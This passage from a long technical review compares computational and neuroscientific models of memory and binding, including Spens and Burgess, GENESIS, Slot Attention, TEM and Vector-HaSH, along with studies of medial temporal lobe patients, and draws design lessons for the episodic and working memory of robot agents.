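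### How closely the model matches people

Spens and Burgess compared the model with human memory using two existing collections. One contains 2,779 descriptions of events from people's own lives and 1,319 retellings of some of them months later. The other contains 458 transcripts of people recalling one of four stories straight after hearing it. In both, the later version was less concrete, detailed and specific than the earlier one. The model's stories changed in the same direction when it rebuilt them from the compressed trace, and again after consolidation.

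Much of this evidence depends on scores that other AI models produced:

| What the researchers measured | How they scored it |
|---|---|
| Similarity between original and recalled stories, and drift towards the Wikipedia topics | Distance between embeddings from a small embedding model |
| Answers to factual questions | Whether the answer's embedding was closer to the right answer than to two wrong ones |
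| Concreteness, detail and specificity, in people and in the model | Ratings from 0 to 1 by the language model gpt-4o-mini |
| New words in "The War of the Ghosts", and how common the words in the stories were | Word counts |

An embedding captures the overall meaning of a passage, so a story in which Jane gets lost will score close to one in which she doesn't. The comparison of trace sizes therefore measures how well the model kept each story's theme, but not how many false statements it added. Language models tend to write general, familiar prose, so if gpt-4o-mini lowers its ratings for this, the ratings may partly reflect the model's style rather than its memory.

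The word counts are less open to this objection. Both people and the model used more common words in recall than the original stories did, but Spens and Burgess point out that someone with a perfect memory might also retell a story in more familiar words. The collection of events from people's own lives can show how descriptions change but not how accurate they are, because nobody recorded what happened. Overall, the model reproduces the direction of several changes seen in human recall, which is a weaker result than matching their size.

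### What GENESIS adds

D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues (2026), in *GENESIS*, built a model that recalls a list of separate events in order, which neither model by Spens and Burgess does. The events are images of coloured handwritten digits. A "cortical" VAE turns each image into a code with separate parts for the digit, the colour and the particular handwriting. A second, "hippocampal" VAE compresses this code further. The system combines the result with a marker of when the image appeared, and uses the combination as a key to look up the cortical code in an external memory.

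The researchers limited each VAE to between 0 and 8 nats per item. A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits, so 8 nats can distinguish about 3,000 equally likely possibilities and 0 nats can distinguish none. As they reduced the capacity of the cortical VAE, errors rose smoothly and different examples of a red 5 looked more alike when recalled, until at 0 nats they all became the same typical red 5.

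In recognition tests with lists of 5 to 200 images, GENESIS did worse on longer lists, as people do, and worse still when its hippocampal VAE had less capacity, because the keys became hard to tell apart. Recalling one item led to the next in the list when the keys relied mainly on the time marker, and to similar items from elsewhere when they relied more on content. GENESIS also remembered the last few items best when tested immediately, but lost most of this advantage after a delay.

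GENESIS can also combine memories. D'Alessandro and colleagues left five digit-colour pairs, such as a green 7, out of its training, then combined the handwriting and digit from one memory with the colour from another. The images kept the shapes of the stored digits better than images the VAE generated from a digit and a colour alone. The researchers suggest that such a combination would become a false memory if the system stored it as a new episode.

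They say that storing codes instead of images fits the theory that the hippocampus acts as an index. This is a loose reading of Teyler and DiScenna, whose index held no content, whereas the stored code is a compressed copy of the image.

| | Spens and Burgess, 2024 | Spens and Burgess, 2026 | GENESIS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Material | Still images and word lists | Short stories, routes and family trees | Coloured digits, alone or in lists |
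| Stored for each event | Code and badly predicted pixels | Gist vector and least predictable phrases | Cortical code, with a compressed and timed key |
| Explains what the others don't | Shifts in the field of view, and which memories survive brain damage | How the content of a story changes through consolidation and forgetting | Order and recency in recall, and how the amount of information kept affects recognition |

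### What the errors mean for a designer

Compression saves space because the decoder can fill in predictable details, but the details it fills in can be false. A rebuilt memory that contains a mistake reads like an accurate one, unlike a damaged file, which usually looks damaged. The mistake will tend to be whatever is most likely in that situation. If someone asked the robot in the office kitchen where the red mug had been, and its memory had dropped this detail as unremarkable, it might answer "on the table" because mugs are usually there.

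Storing surprising details reduces recall errors but doesn't eliminate them, because a detail can matter without being surprising. Spens and Burgess expect moderately surprising details to be most at risk, since they are too ordinary for the system to store and too unusual for the cortex to predict, but they did not test this. A designer who knows that people will ask about mugs should have the agent store their positions even when they are predictable.

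It should also be clear which parts of a recalled memory came from storage. The 2024 model pastes the stored pixels into the rebuilt image, so it could easily record which ones are original. In the 2026 model, the language model receives stored phrases to include but writes the whole story afresh, and it may change or omit them. The finished text doesn't distinguish stored words from invented ones. An agent could instead quote the stored phrases exactly and mark everything else as reconstruction.

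For text, the saving may not be worth the errors. Spens and Burgess measure a trace in tokens, which makes a gist vector look tiny. But a single token in Mistral 7B is a list of 4,096 numbers, about 8,000 bytes at two bytes each, while Jane's whole story takes about 210. The gist vector therefore saves room in the context window but takes more disk space than the text. An agent that handles text can keep the originals and compress only what it gives the language model. The case for storing a code is much stronger for images and video, which take up far more space.

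Codes also become out of date. If the language model changes, an old gist vector may no longer mean what it did when the system stored it, and retraining would cause the same problem for the HP Labs store. Spens and Burgess suggest that this drift could contribute to forgetting in the hippocampus. In an agent, it would make old memories gradually less accurate without any sign that they had changed. If engineers keep the originals, they can encode them again after each change. They can also train the model on the originals instead of its own reconstructions, so that it doesn't learn inventions like Jane's search for the office.

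## Does working memory for objects and relations depend on the medial temporal lobe?

In the HP Labs design, objects and relations such as "red mug on table" enter working memory first, and the episodic store records only the changes. This assumes that working memory can keep a mug linked to its place without help from the store. However, some patients with MTL damage lose track of which object was where within seconds, and researchers disagree about why. Neuroscientists had long assumed that the MTL supported lasting memory and that other regions kept information available for a few seconds, a division similar to the one in the HP Labs design.

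### The classical view

H.M.'s short-term memory survived his operation, and other patients showed the same pattern. *Evolving perspectives of medial temporal memory function* (Hawkins and Yonelinas, 2024) describes an early study in which patients with MTL damage recalled short sequences of words normally for up to 12 seconds. The same patients could recall a list of nouns normally straight away, but not 30 seconds later. K.F., a man with an injury to the left parietal lobe, could repeat only one or two digits, but his long-term memory was intact. Since short-term and long-term memory can each fail without the other, they probably depend on different parts of the brain.

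Memory for places seemed to follow the same rule. Six patients with hippocampal damage remembered locations as well as healthy people did until the delay reached 24 seconds. Brain scans showed activity in the frontal lobe while people kept a face or the position of some dots in mind. But none of these studies tested whether people remembered which object had been in which place.

### Objects, places and pairings

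Olson and colleagues (2006) tested this in patients with MTL amnesia. The patients saw three objects, one after another, each in a different position on a grid of nine. After 1 or 8 seconds, they took one of three tests.

| Test | What appeared | What the person had to remember |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One of the three objects or a new one, in the centre | The objects |
| Location | A black circle in a position that had held an object or in an empty one | The positions |
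| Pairing | One of the objects, in its own position or in another object's | Which object was where |

In the pairing test, the object and the position were both familiar, so people had to remember the combination to answer correctly. The patients remembered objects and locations as well as healthy people, but were much worse at remembering the pairings after 8 seconds. Patients with damage only to the hippocampus had a similar deficit. In another experiment by Olson's group, however, patients with MTL damage had trouble remembering as few as three locations over 4 seconds, with no pairing involved. MTL damage may therefore impair more than binding.

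Hannula and colleagues (2006) tested memory using scenes, such as a room with several pieces of furniture, and faces superimposed on scenes. *The role of the hippocampus in flexible cognition and social behavior* (2014) reports that patients with hippocampal amnesia were worse than healthy people at linking these elements, even at very short delays. In the furniture experiment, the patients could tell scenes they had seen from new ones but were poor at noticing that an object had moved (*Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited*, 2014).

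*Short-term memory for spatial, sequential and duration information* (Manohar, Pertzov and Husain, 2017) describes another test, called "What was where?", that shows this kind of mistake directly. People see one or three abstract patterns on a touchscreen. After a delay, they choose which of two patterns they saw and drag it to where it had been. Sometimes they choose the right pattern but put it almost exactly where a different one was. This swap error suggests that they remember the patterns and the positions but have lost the links between them.

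Healthy people make swap errors too, especially after longer delays or when the items were close together. Patients with a form of limbic encephalitis made unusually many, although they remembered patterns and positions normally when tested on each alone. Symptom-free carriers of mutations for inherited Alzheimer's disease also made unusually many. Carriers with a smaller hippocampus had more trouble with the pairings.

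Encephalitis and Alzheimer's disease can damage other regions as well. Surgery leaves a better-defined injury, but studies of surgical patients haven't settled which region matters. In *Spatial Binding Impairments in Visual Working Memory following Temporal Lobectomy*, Alenazi, Al-Joudi and colleagues (2022) tested 13 people who had lost part of one temporal lobe to epilepsy surgery. The patients saw a coloured triangle and a coloured square side by side, and 1.5 seconds later had to name the colour of one of them, identified either by its position or by its shape. They often gave the colour of the other shape.

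Patients with surgery on the left made more swap errors when the cue was a position than when it was a shape, while the reverse was true of healthy people and patients with surgery on the right. According to the surgical records, the hippocampus was damaged in six of the seven right-sided patients but only two of the six left-sided ones, so hippocampal damage probably didn't cause the left-sided patients' difficulty with position cues.

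### What scans show about the division of labour

In *Medial Temporal Lobe Coding of Item and Spatial Information during Relational Binding*, Libby, Hannula and Ranganath (2014) scanned healthy people while they remembered arrangements of objects. Activity patterns in the perirhinal cortex and the temporal pole carried information about individual objects, while patterns in the parahippocampal cortex and the back of the hippocampus carried information about the set of locations. People whose activity patterns in the front of the right hippocampus stayed more consistent from seeing the objects through the delay remembered the pairings more accurately. These results match the usual account of long-term memory, in which the hippocampus links what the AT and PM networks represent.

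The MTL's involvement may not depend on spatial information. Piekema, Rijpkema and colleagues (2010) found in *Dissociating the Neural Correlates of Intra-Item and Inter-Item Working-Memory Binding* that the MTL was also active when people had to link a face to a house. They suggest that it becomes involved when someone has to connect things represented in different parts of the brain.

### The objection from Squire's laboratory

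A memory test with a delay of only a few seconds may still depend on long-term memory. If the material exceeds what a person can keep in mind, healthy people can also use long-term memory, which amnesic patients can't do, so the patients will do worse even if their working memory is normal.

Squire's laboratory tested this by varying the number of objects. Four patients with MTL lesions studied objects on a table and, after one second, tried to reproduce the arrangement on another table. They did as well as healthy people with three objects or fewer, but with more objects their performance "abruptly collapsed", according to Squire in HealthDay's *Brain Damage May Not Harm Short-Term Spatial Memory After All*. If the MTL were necessary for linking any object to a place, the patients should have had trouble with two or three objects as well.

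This explanation fits Hannula's experiments, in which participants saw a continuous series of new and repeated scenes and had to remember several at once. It fits Olson's less well because three objects were within the patients' range, although their attention had more time to wander during the 8-second delay. It is hardest to apply to the surgical patients, who had to remember only two shapes for 1.5 seconds.

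The argument also depends on there being a point at which working memory runs out. Manohar and colleagues report that when healthy people point to remembered locations, their accuracy falls steadily as the number of items rises from one to eight, without levelling off. Experimenters therefore can't assume that working memory can hold three items but not four. This steady decline doesn't rule out a sudden drop in patients, though, because healthy people could be relying more on long-term memory as items are added.

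Scans have a similar weakness, because MTL activity during a delay may come from storing the material in long-term memory. *Hippocampal subfield and medial temporal cortical persistent activity during working memory* (2015) interprets the activity this way.

Xie, Cappiello and colleagues (2023), in *The entorhinal-DG/CA3 pathway in the medial temporal lobe retains visual working memory*, used a design that answers part of the objection. Sixteen people saw two striped patterns and were then cued to remember the angle of one for about 9 seconds. The researchers could reconstruct the cued angle from activity in part of the entorhinal cortex and in the dentate gyrus and CA3, the regions that researchers associate with pattern separation. They could not reconstruct the other angle, so the activity wasn't just left over from seeing the patterns. The reconstruction was also better on trials where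 people reproduced the angle more accurately. Remembering one angle is well within the capacity of working memory, but people might also have been storing it in long-term memory. A scan also can't show whether they needed this activity to remember the angle.

### Jon's intact binding

Jon, the amnesic patient who could imagine scenes normally, is the strongest case on Squire's side. In *Intact high‐resolution working memory binding in a patient with developmental amnesia*, Allen, Atkinson and colleagues (2022) showed Jon four coloured bars at different angles for one second. One second later, a bar appeared in one of the colours, and Jon had to rotate it to the angle it had before. In a second task, he had to point to where a coloured square had been. Earlier tests had required only coarse answers, so they could not rule out some researchers' suspicion that the hippocampus was necessary only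 for fine detail.

Jon did at least as well as nine healthy people. A statistical model estimated that he never guessed in the first task, and in the second he placed more squares within a centimetre of the right spot than they did. When the researchers showed the items one at a time, which makes binding harder, his answers about angle were significantly more precise than those of 11 healthy people. Jon could also handle four items, one more than Squire's patients could.

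In reply, Hannula's side argues in *Short-term retention of relational memory in amnesia revisited* that a colour and a shape can merge into a single object, and that remembering one object doesn't require the hippocampus. Results from another patient, KA, support this distinction. According to *Refining understanding of working memory buffers through the construct of binding* (2019), KA had damage to the wider hippocampal system but remembered which colour went with which shape, until a 15-second delay filled with a verbal task erased the memory. But the reply doesn't cover Jon's second task, which linked a colour to a position.

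Jon's age when the damage occurred may be a better explanation. Allen and colleagues note that an adult who becomes amnesic has spent years using working memory and long-term memory together, whereas a brain injured very early may organise itself differently. Jon's case therefore shows that a human brain can bind objects to places over a delay of a second with very little hippocampus, but not whether a healthy adult's brain normally does so.

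### A sense that something has changed

Hawkins and Yonelinas propose that the hippocampus supplies a familiarity signal in working memory. This almost reverses the usual account of long-term memory, in which familiarity depends on the perirhinal cortex. In a typical experiment, people compare two pictures a moment apart and rate how confident they are that the pictures match. Sometimes they can identify what changed, and sometimes they only sense, with less confidence, that the picture is different. Patients with medial temporal lobe damage identified changes as often as healthy people did, but they were worse at sensing changes they couldn't identify.

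One experiment used unfamiliar objects called fribbles, shown for half a second each with half a second between them. Patients detected changes to one part of an object normally, but often missed an expansion or contraction of the whole object. Goodrich (2019) concludes that the MTL is critical even for a single item, specifically for sensing a change without identifying it.

Remembering one object over half a second is very unlikely to overload working memory, so these results are harder to explain under Squire's account than most. But they depend on a statistical model that divides confidence ratings into two processes, and many of them come from Yonelinas's own laboratory. The proposal also doesn't easily explain swap errors, because sensing that a display has changed doesn't tell someone where to drag a pattern on a touchscreen.

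### Recordings from inside the human brain

Recordings from electrodes in people with epilepsy show that the MTL is active while they keep something in mind. *Dataset of human-single neuron activity during a Sternberg working memory task* (2024) contains recordings from 21 patients who remembered one to three pictures, chosen because particular neurons responded to them. Those neurons stayed active after the pictures disappeared. Neurons in the MTL also respond to relations between concepts, according to *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations* (2021).

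Memory for sounds looks different. Berger, Billig and colleagues (2025), in *Brain-wide single-neuron bases of working memory for sounds in humans*, recorded 1,269 neurons in several brain regions while people remembered a tone. Most of the neurons whose activity changed during the delay became less active.

*Ramping-up hippocampal ripples and their neocortical coupling support human visual short-term memory* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) examined ripples, which are brief bursts of fast activity in the hippocampus. Thirteen patients studied a word and a picture, kept the picture in mind for 7 seconds, then decided whether a new picture was the same or just very similar. Ripples became more frequent during the delay on correct trials but not on incorrect ones. On correct trials, ripples in the hippocampus and the side of the temporal lobe also coincided more often, and around these moments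 a computer program could better identify the category of the remembered picture.

Liu and colleagues then checked whether ripples merely reflected long-term storage. The increase was the same whether or not patients remembered the picture in a later test, which counts against that explanation. But patients saw each picture three times and knew its word would matter later, so they had reason to use long-term memory throughout. The average ripple rate during the delay was also no higher on correct trials than on incorrect ones.

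Other recent work finds binding in the cortex. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Neural mechanisms of feature binding in working memory*, argue that earlier scans were unfair comparisons, because people had to remember two features in the binding condition and only one in the other. In their study, 40 people remembered the colours and positions of discs in both conditions, but had to know which colour went where in only one. No region was more active in that condition, but connections among the insula, prefrontal cortex and areas for movement and touch were stronger. The map used to analyse these connections covered only the cortex, so it couldn't reveal a contribution from the hippocampus. *Alpha phase coding supports feature binding during working memory maintenance* (2026) also links swap errors to less synchronised activity across sensorimotor areas.

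### Consequences for an agent's working memory

The evidence doesn't justify making working memory entirely dependent on the episodic store. Jon could keep track of objects and places for a second despite a badly damaged MTL, and so could Squire's patients when they had three objects or fewer to remember. But separating the two completely would be a mistake, since healthy people may use long-term memory whenever working memory is full. The HP Labs store suits a partial separation because it records a relation as soon as it enters working memory. If "blue mug on shelf" drops out of working memory a few seconds later, the robot can search the store before saying it doesn't know where the mug is.

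Olson's three tests would be a good check on such a system. An agent might remember every mug and every surface but still put the red mug on the wrong surface, and a single overall score would not show this. Engineers should test pairings separately, with one to perhaps eight objects, and repeat the test with the episodic store disconnected. If accuracy without the store falls suddenly at a certain number of objects, working memory has a limit that the store had masked. If it falls even with two objects, the network has learned to rely on the store for binding, as the brains of adults who later became amnesic may have learned to rely on the medial temporal lobe. Training the working memory without the store for part of the time might prevent this.

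A general signal of change would also be easy to add. The agent could compare a summary of its working memory with one from a moment earlier, and look at the scene again if they differ. This would be useful whether or not Hawkins and Yonelinas are right about the hippocampus, because an agent that misidentifies one relation could still detect that the kitchen no longer looks the same.

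## How do neural networks keep track of objects and relations?

Before an agent can store "red mug on table", it has to work out which colour, shape and place go together, which researchers call the binding problem. The HP Labs design leaves this to its object and scene blocks. Patients with MTL damage can remember several objects and several positions but lose track of which object was where. A neural network can make the same mistake for a different reason, because its representation of a picture may never have contained the pairings.

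### One picture in one vector

Suppose a picture shows a red cube to the left of a blue ball. A simple code could describe each object with six numbers, and a network could summarise the picture by averaging the two descriptions.

| | Red | Blue | Cube | Ball | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cube on the left | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Blue ball on the right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
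| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A blue cube to the left of a red ball gives the same average as a red ball to the left of a blue cube, or a blue ball to the left of a red cube. The average shows that the picture contains something red and a cube, but not whether the cube is red, and no later processing can recover this from the average.

One remedy is to multiply the properties together, which gives a separate number for every combination, such as "red cube on the left". That takes eight numbers here, and each of the four pictures gets a different code. But the code grows quickly. Ten colours, ten shapes and ten positions need 30 numbers if each property has its own number, and 1,000 if each combination does. What a network learns about red cubes also no longer carries over automatically to red balls.

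Real networks can encode some combinations of properties before they summarise a picture, rather than simply averaging lists of them. Researchers therefore have to measure how much binding survives in each model. Designers who don't want to rely on that binding have tried keeping a separate code for each object, writing the relations down explicitly, and multiplying only an object's code by a code for its position.

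### Object slots

*Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention* (Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues, 2020) represents the objects in an image with a fixed number of vectors called slots, each of which can represent any object. An ordinary image network first produces a vector for each small region of the image. The slots start at random values, and over three rounds each one collects information from the regions that match it best.

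In ordinary attention, each slot would divide its attention among the regions, and nothing would stop every slot from choosing the cube. Slot Attention divides each region among the slots instead:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{M_{ij}}}{\sum_{l} e^{M_{il}}}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ measures how well region $i$ matches slot $j$, and the sum runs over all the slots. The more of a region one slot takes, the less remains for the others. A small recurrent network then updates each slot using the average of the regions, weighted by the slot's share of each.

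For example, suppose slot A matches the cube with a score of 3 and the ball with a score of 1, while slot B matches them with scores of 2 and 1. Both slots prefer the cube. After one round, their contents would be:

| | Ordinary attention | Slot Attention |
|---|---|---|
| Slot A | 88% cube, 12% ball | 59% cube, 41% ball |
| Slot B | 73% cube, 27% ball | 35% cube, 65% ball |

Slot B matched the cube better than the ball, but most of the cube went to slot A, so slot B now contains more of the ball. Later rounds sharpen the division. Locatello and colleagues saw this in their trained networks, where a slot often covered parts of several objects after the first round but specialised in one by the second.

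The network can learn this without labels. A decoder turns each slot into a partial image, with a mask that shows which pixels it covers, and training only reduces the difference between the combined partial images and the original picture. The researchers scored how well the masks matched the true objects, where 0 is random and 100 is perfect. Slot Attention scored 98.8 on rendered 3D scenes with up to six objects and 91.3 on flat shapes. A similar network with ordinary layers in place of Slot Attention scored about 60 on both. The method also worked on grey versions of the 3D scenes, so it didn't depend on colour to separate objects. When the researchers raised the number of slots from 7 to 11, it still worked well on scenes with more objects than it had seen in training.

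At a single moment, slots supply what the HP Labs object block needs, one vector for each object with its properties together. They are much less complete as a working memory. Locatello and colleagues used only single still images, and the order of the slots is random, so the cube might be in slot 2 now and slot 5 a second later. An agent could start each new frame from the slots of the previous one, but it would still need a way to keep the slot for a mug that is hidden from view. Slots also contain no explicit relations, so even if they record positions, another network has to compute that the cube is to the left of the ball.

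The scenes were also artificial, and the researchers expected the method to struggle with complicated backgrounds and textures. Five years later, researchers were still working on applying object-centric methods to real scenes, as in *Learning Object-Centric Representations Based on Slots in Real World Scenarios* (2025).

### Scene graphs

A scene graph represents each object as a node and each relation as a labelled link, or edge, between two nodes. The graph of the picture has a node for the red cube, a node for the blue ball, and an edge from the cube to the ball labelled "left of". Each node records its object's colour, so the four pictures with the same average have four different graphs.

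Murphy and colleagues don't explain how the vector for "red mug on table" in the HP Labs design identifies the mug and the table. A graph fills this gap because an edge can hold the identifiers of both. When someone moves the mug to the sink, the agent replaces the mug's edge to the table with one to the sink, and the mug keeps its node. The agent can then find the mug's latest position by following the edge from that node. An agent can also keep a long history this way, as Soar's episodic memory does by storing changes to a graph.

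A robot can build such a graph from camera images. A detector finds the objects, depth measurements place them in the room, and rules or another network supply relations such as "on" and "inside". It is better to store each object's coordinates and compute relations such as "left of" only when someone asks, because forty objects form 1,560 ordered pairs, and "left of" reverses when the robot walks to the other side of the table.

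Keeping the graph up to date is harder than storing it. Each time the robot sees a red mug, it has to decide whether this is the mug it already has a node for. If it mistakes a new mug for the old one, a single node combines the histories of two mugs. If it mistakes the old mug for a new one, the graph has one mug on the table and another in the sink when only one exists.

Scene graphs come closest to the working memory that the MTL-based proposals assume, since they hold objects and relations and last as long as the agent needs them. But they pair objects with the right relations only if perception has identified those pairings correctly. A graph built from images can contain a wrong pairing that looks exactly like a correct one.

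### Multiplying structure by content

Scene graphs record relations but don't by themselves supply the rules that relations follow. If Bob is Cat's brother and Cat is Fran's mother, then Fran is Bob's niece, whoever they are. A network that has learned this rule can infer the third fact about a new family from the first two.

Whittington, Muller and colleagues (2020), in *The Tolman-Eichenbaum Machine*, built a model of the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex that learns such rules. The model, TEM for short, keeps a code $g$ for a position in an abstract structure, such as a place in a room or in a family tree, and a separate code $x$ for what is there. Whittington and colleagues identify $g$ with the medial entorhinal cortex and $x$ with the lateral entorhinal cortex, which on the usual account carry the signals of the PM and AT networks to the hippocampus. The model's hippocampus binds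 the two codes by multiplying every element of one by every element of the other:

$$p = \text{flatten}(x^{\top} g)$$

"Flatten" means writing the table of products as one long list. The model stores each $p$ by strengthening connections between cells that are active together, as in Hopfield's network.

To update the position code, TEM uses a separate set of weights $W_a$ for each action or relation $a$:

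$$g_{t+1} = \sigma(g_t W_a)$$

where $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. An agent that starts at a cat, goes north to a dog, east to a frog, south to a pig and then west should expect the cat. It has never gone west from the pig, so a record of its past moves wouldn't help. But if training has set the weights properly, the four moves cancel out and $g$ returns to its starting value.

Suppose each of the four places and each animal has a code with a single 1 in it. Then each memory has 16 elements, one for each pairing of animal and place, and the memory of the cat has its 1 at "cat, starting place". To find out what is at the starting place, the model uses a query with a 1 at every pairing of an animal with that place. This query overlaps only with the memory of the cat, and adding up the recovered memory over places gives the code for the cat. The model can also use the code for the frog to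 retrieve the frog's place.

Family relations work the same way, except that the order matters. The relation "uncle" must change $g$ in the same way as "father" followed by "brother", but not "brother" followed by "father", because a brother's father is one's own father. TEM learns these rules by trying to predict its next observation in many environments that have the same structure but different contents. The weights for $g$ change slowly and carry over between environments, while the connections that store the memories change at every step and are cleared when TEM enters a new environment.

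After training, TEM correctly inferred unobserved relations in new families and ordered lists. In new grids, its accuracy depended on how many places it had visited, not how many of the paths between them it had taken. This can save a lot of exploration. Whittington and colleagues show a small grid in which 18 steps are enough to infer all 42 links.

Given the picture at the start of this section, TEM would bind "left" to the red cube and "right" to the blue ball. It could reuse the same position codes for a mug and a bottle, as a general scene block would need to. To answer "What is left of the ball?", it would recover the ball's position, apply the weights for moving left, and recall what is there.

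But TEM binds whole objects to positions and doesn't bind colours to shapes. It receives one ready-made symbol at a time, with a label for the move that led to it, so it would need something like slots to process a camera image. Each place in its environments also kept the same contents, so the experiments don't show how well it would track the mugs if someone moved them.

### What the model predicted about the hippocampus

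When Whittington and colleagues trained TEM on grids, many of its $g$ units resembled grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced points as an animal moves. Its $p$ units resembled place cells. When the training favoured movement towards objects, some $g$ units responded whenever the agent was at a certain distance and direction from any object, as some cells in the entorhinal cortex of rodents do.

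The most informative test concerned remapping, in which a rat's place cells fire in new locations when it moves to a different box. TEM predicts that these locations are partly constrained, whereas researchers had thought they were random. In the model, each place cell combines a position code with an observation, so it should move to a spot where the grid cells that drive it are also active.

Whittington and colleagues checked this in existing recordings from seven rats and four mice. They measured how active each grid cell was where each place cell fired most, then compared these values between two environments. The correlation was 0.32 in the rats (115 pairs of cells) and 0.27 in the mice (64 pairs), both higher than expected by chance. The correlation in TEM was 0.31.

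These correlations are modest, but they are evidence against completely random remapping. They are weaker evidence for TEM in particular, because other models in which grid cells drive place cells make a similar prediction.

In another laboratory's experiment, mice ran around a track and received a reward every fourth lap. Some of their hippocampal cells responded at a particular location on only one of the four laps, and still responded on the same lap when the surroundings changed. TEM learned units that behaved the same way. It also predicts that cells in the medial entorhinal cortex follow the four-lap cycle, but the experiment didn't record from that region.

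### TEM as a transformer

Whittington, Warren and Behrens (2021), in *Relating transformers to models and neural representations of the hippocampal formation*, showed that TEM's recall is close to the attention operation in a transformer. If the model takes a single step of recall without the nonlinear function, and its weighting of the memories is constant, recall reduces to the expression on the left:

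$$(\alpha\, g_t G^{\top})X \qquad \text{compared with} \qquad \text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{g_t G^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)X$$

The rows of $G$ are the earlier positions, the rows of $X$ are the observations made there, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The model compares the current position with every earlier one and returns a weighted sum of the observations. The expression on the right is attention without the softmax, with positions as the queries and keys and observations as the values. The model's retrieval is therefore closely related to attention but not strictly equivalent to it.

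An ordinary transformer numbers its inputs in order, but Whittington and colleagues built one that computes each position code from the previous code and the latest action, as TEM does. Its position codes also came to resemble grid cells. This transformer learned from far fewer examples than the original TEM, although the researchers hadn't optimised TEM for speed and say the comparison isn't fair.

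The transformer version also avoids the large codes that multiplication produces. Suppose the hippocampus had to bind a place, an object and a sound, each with a code of 100 numbers. TEM's full product would have a million elements. The transformer version stores the three codes separately, as 300 numbers, and links them with one memory cell per event, much as in the indexing theory. Any one of the codes can then retrieve the other two. But the number of memory cells grows with the number of events.

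### Vector-HaSH and its fixed positions

Vector-HaSH, described in *Episodic and associative memory from spatial scaffolds in the hippocampus* (Chandra, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), keeps its addresses separate from their content. The addresses are position codes, as in TEM, but the model doesn't learn them from experience. Its grid cells form modules, and each module repeats its pattern over a different distance. Modules that repeat every 3, 4 and 5 steps in two dimensions have 9, 16 and 25 states, so 50 grid cells can represent 9 × 16 × 25 = 3,600 positions. The connections from the grid cells to the hippocampus are random and never change. The connections back to the grid cells are set once, early on, and then stay fixed. Only the connections between the hippocampus and the sensory areas keep changing as the model learns.

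A partial cue activates an approximate hippocampal pattern, which settles on the nearest of the fixed positions. The network then uses that position to recover the content. It can recall as many items perfectly as it has hippocampal cells. Beyond that, the detail in each item falls in inverse proportion to the number stored. With 400 hippocampal cells, it would recall up to 400 items perfectly, and with 3,600 items it would keep about a ninth of the detail in each.

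| | TEM | Vector-HaSH |
|---|---|---|
| Position codes | Learned from many environments | Fixed in advance, in two dimensions |
| Connections to the model's hippocampus | Multiply position by content | Random and fixed from the grid cells, learned from the senses |
| Rules it can apply to new contents | Spatial, family and order relations | Movement in space |
| Memories of earlier environments | Cleared on entering a new one | Kept, with less detail as more accumulate |

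Chandra and colleagues had the model learn 11 rooms one after another. Without rehearsal, it could still work out its position in the first room from the landmarks there, although it recalled the landmarks less precisely than before. It also recalled a sequence of 14,000 positions, because at each step it only had to retrieve a two-dimensional movement to the next position rather than the whole next pattern. A Hopfield network adapted for sequences failed within about 50 steps.

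A family tree doesn't fit naturally into a two-dimensional grid. Vector-HaSH could store Bob, Cat and Fran as a sequence, but nothing in their positions would imply that Fran is Bob's niece. It is therefore a better model for a lasting episodic store, while TEM is a better model for a working memory used to reason about relations.

Neuroscience has not settled which kind of code the brain uses. Gershman, Fiete and Irie (2025), in *Key-value memory in the brain*, note that grid cells keep the same relations to one another in different environments and behavioural states, which fits fixed codes. Fiete is also an author of Vector-HaSH. However, *Slow synaptic plasticity from the hippocampus underlies gradual mapping and fragmentation* builds on Vector-HaSH but changes how the connections from the hippocampus to the grid cells learn and adds a second, slower timescale. The brain's positions may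 therefore be less fixed than the original model assumes. For an engineer, the random connections aren't essential, since Chuma and colleagues replace them with a deterministic calculation that gives the same addresses every time.

### Binding in vision-language models

Most vision-language models, which take in pictures as well as text, have no slots, graph or separate position code of this kind. They usually process pictures with a vision transformer, which produces one vector for each patch of the picture and often a summary vector for the whole. *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models* (2024) interpreted the failures of models at the time as cases of the binding problem.

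*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) still describes such models as markedly worse than the brain at binding. Their accuracy drops noticeably in pictures with several objects, especially if the objects are crowded or share features. The paper cites studies from 2023 to 2025 for this, which are better evidence about earlier models than about the newest ones. It also introduces a measure of how much information about the pairings is in a model's internal vectors, and applies it separately to the summary vector and the full set of patch vectors.

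That distinction matters for an agent's memory because a store that keeps one embedding for each photograph can search only those summaries. If the summaries don't preserve which color goes with which object, a search for "red cube, blue ball" will return pictures of blue cubes and red balls just as readily, even if the patches contained enough information to tell them apart.

Some binding mechanisms develop during training without being designed. *Visual symbolic mechanisms* (Assouel, Campbell and Webb, 2025) reports that earlier work found that language models use internal indices that identify an item without describing it. Assouel and colleagues found that vision-language models use similar indices, which are based on an object's location and independent of its content. This resembles TEM's separation of position from content, although the models learned it from ordinary training data.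 They also traced binding errors directly to failures in these mechanisms, which suggests that engineers could try to repair them.

An index of this kind exists only while the model is processing the picture. To remember the scene in a later session, the agent has to write something down, perhaps "red cube to the left of blue ball". This note records which colour belongs to which object, and the agent can read it without the image. But if the model swaps the colours when it writes the note, the agent can't correct the error later unless it has also kept the image.

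## How do agents learn from stored episodes?

An agent that has stored "red mug on table" can look up the record, or train a network on many such records until it learns where people usually leave mugs. Lookup works after a single event. Training can produce general knowledge, but a network that trains only on new cases tends to lose what it learned from the old ones. According to complementary learning systems theory, the brain solves this problem by dividing the work between the hippocampus and the cortex.

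### Why new learning overwrites old

In 1989 McCloskey and Cohen gave a small neural network a memory task that psychologists had used with people. The learner memorises a list of word pairs, such as "locomotive" and "dishtowel", and then a second list that pairs the same first words with new ones, such as "locomotive" and "banana". People who have mastered the second list can still recall more than half of the first, but the network lost almost all of the first list before it got anything right on the second.

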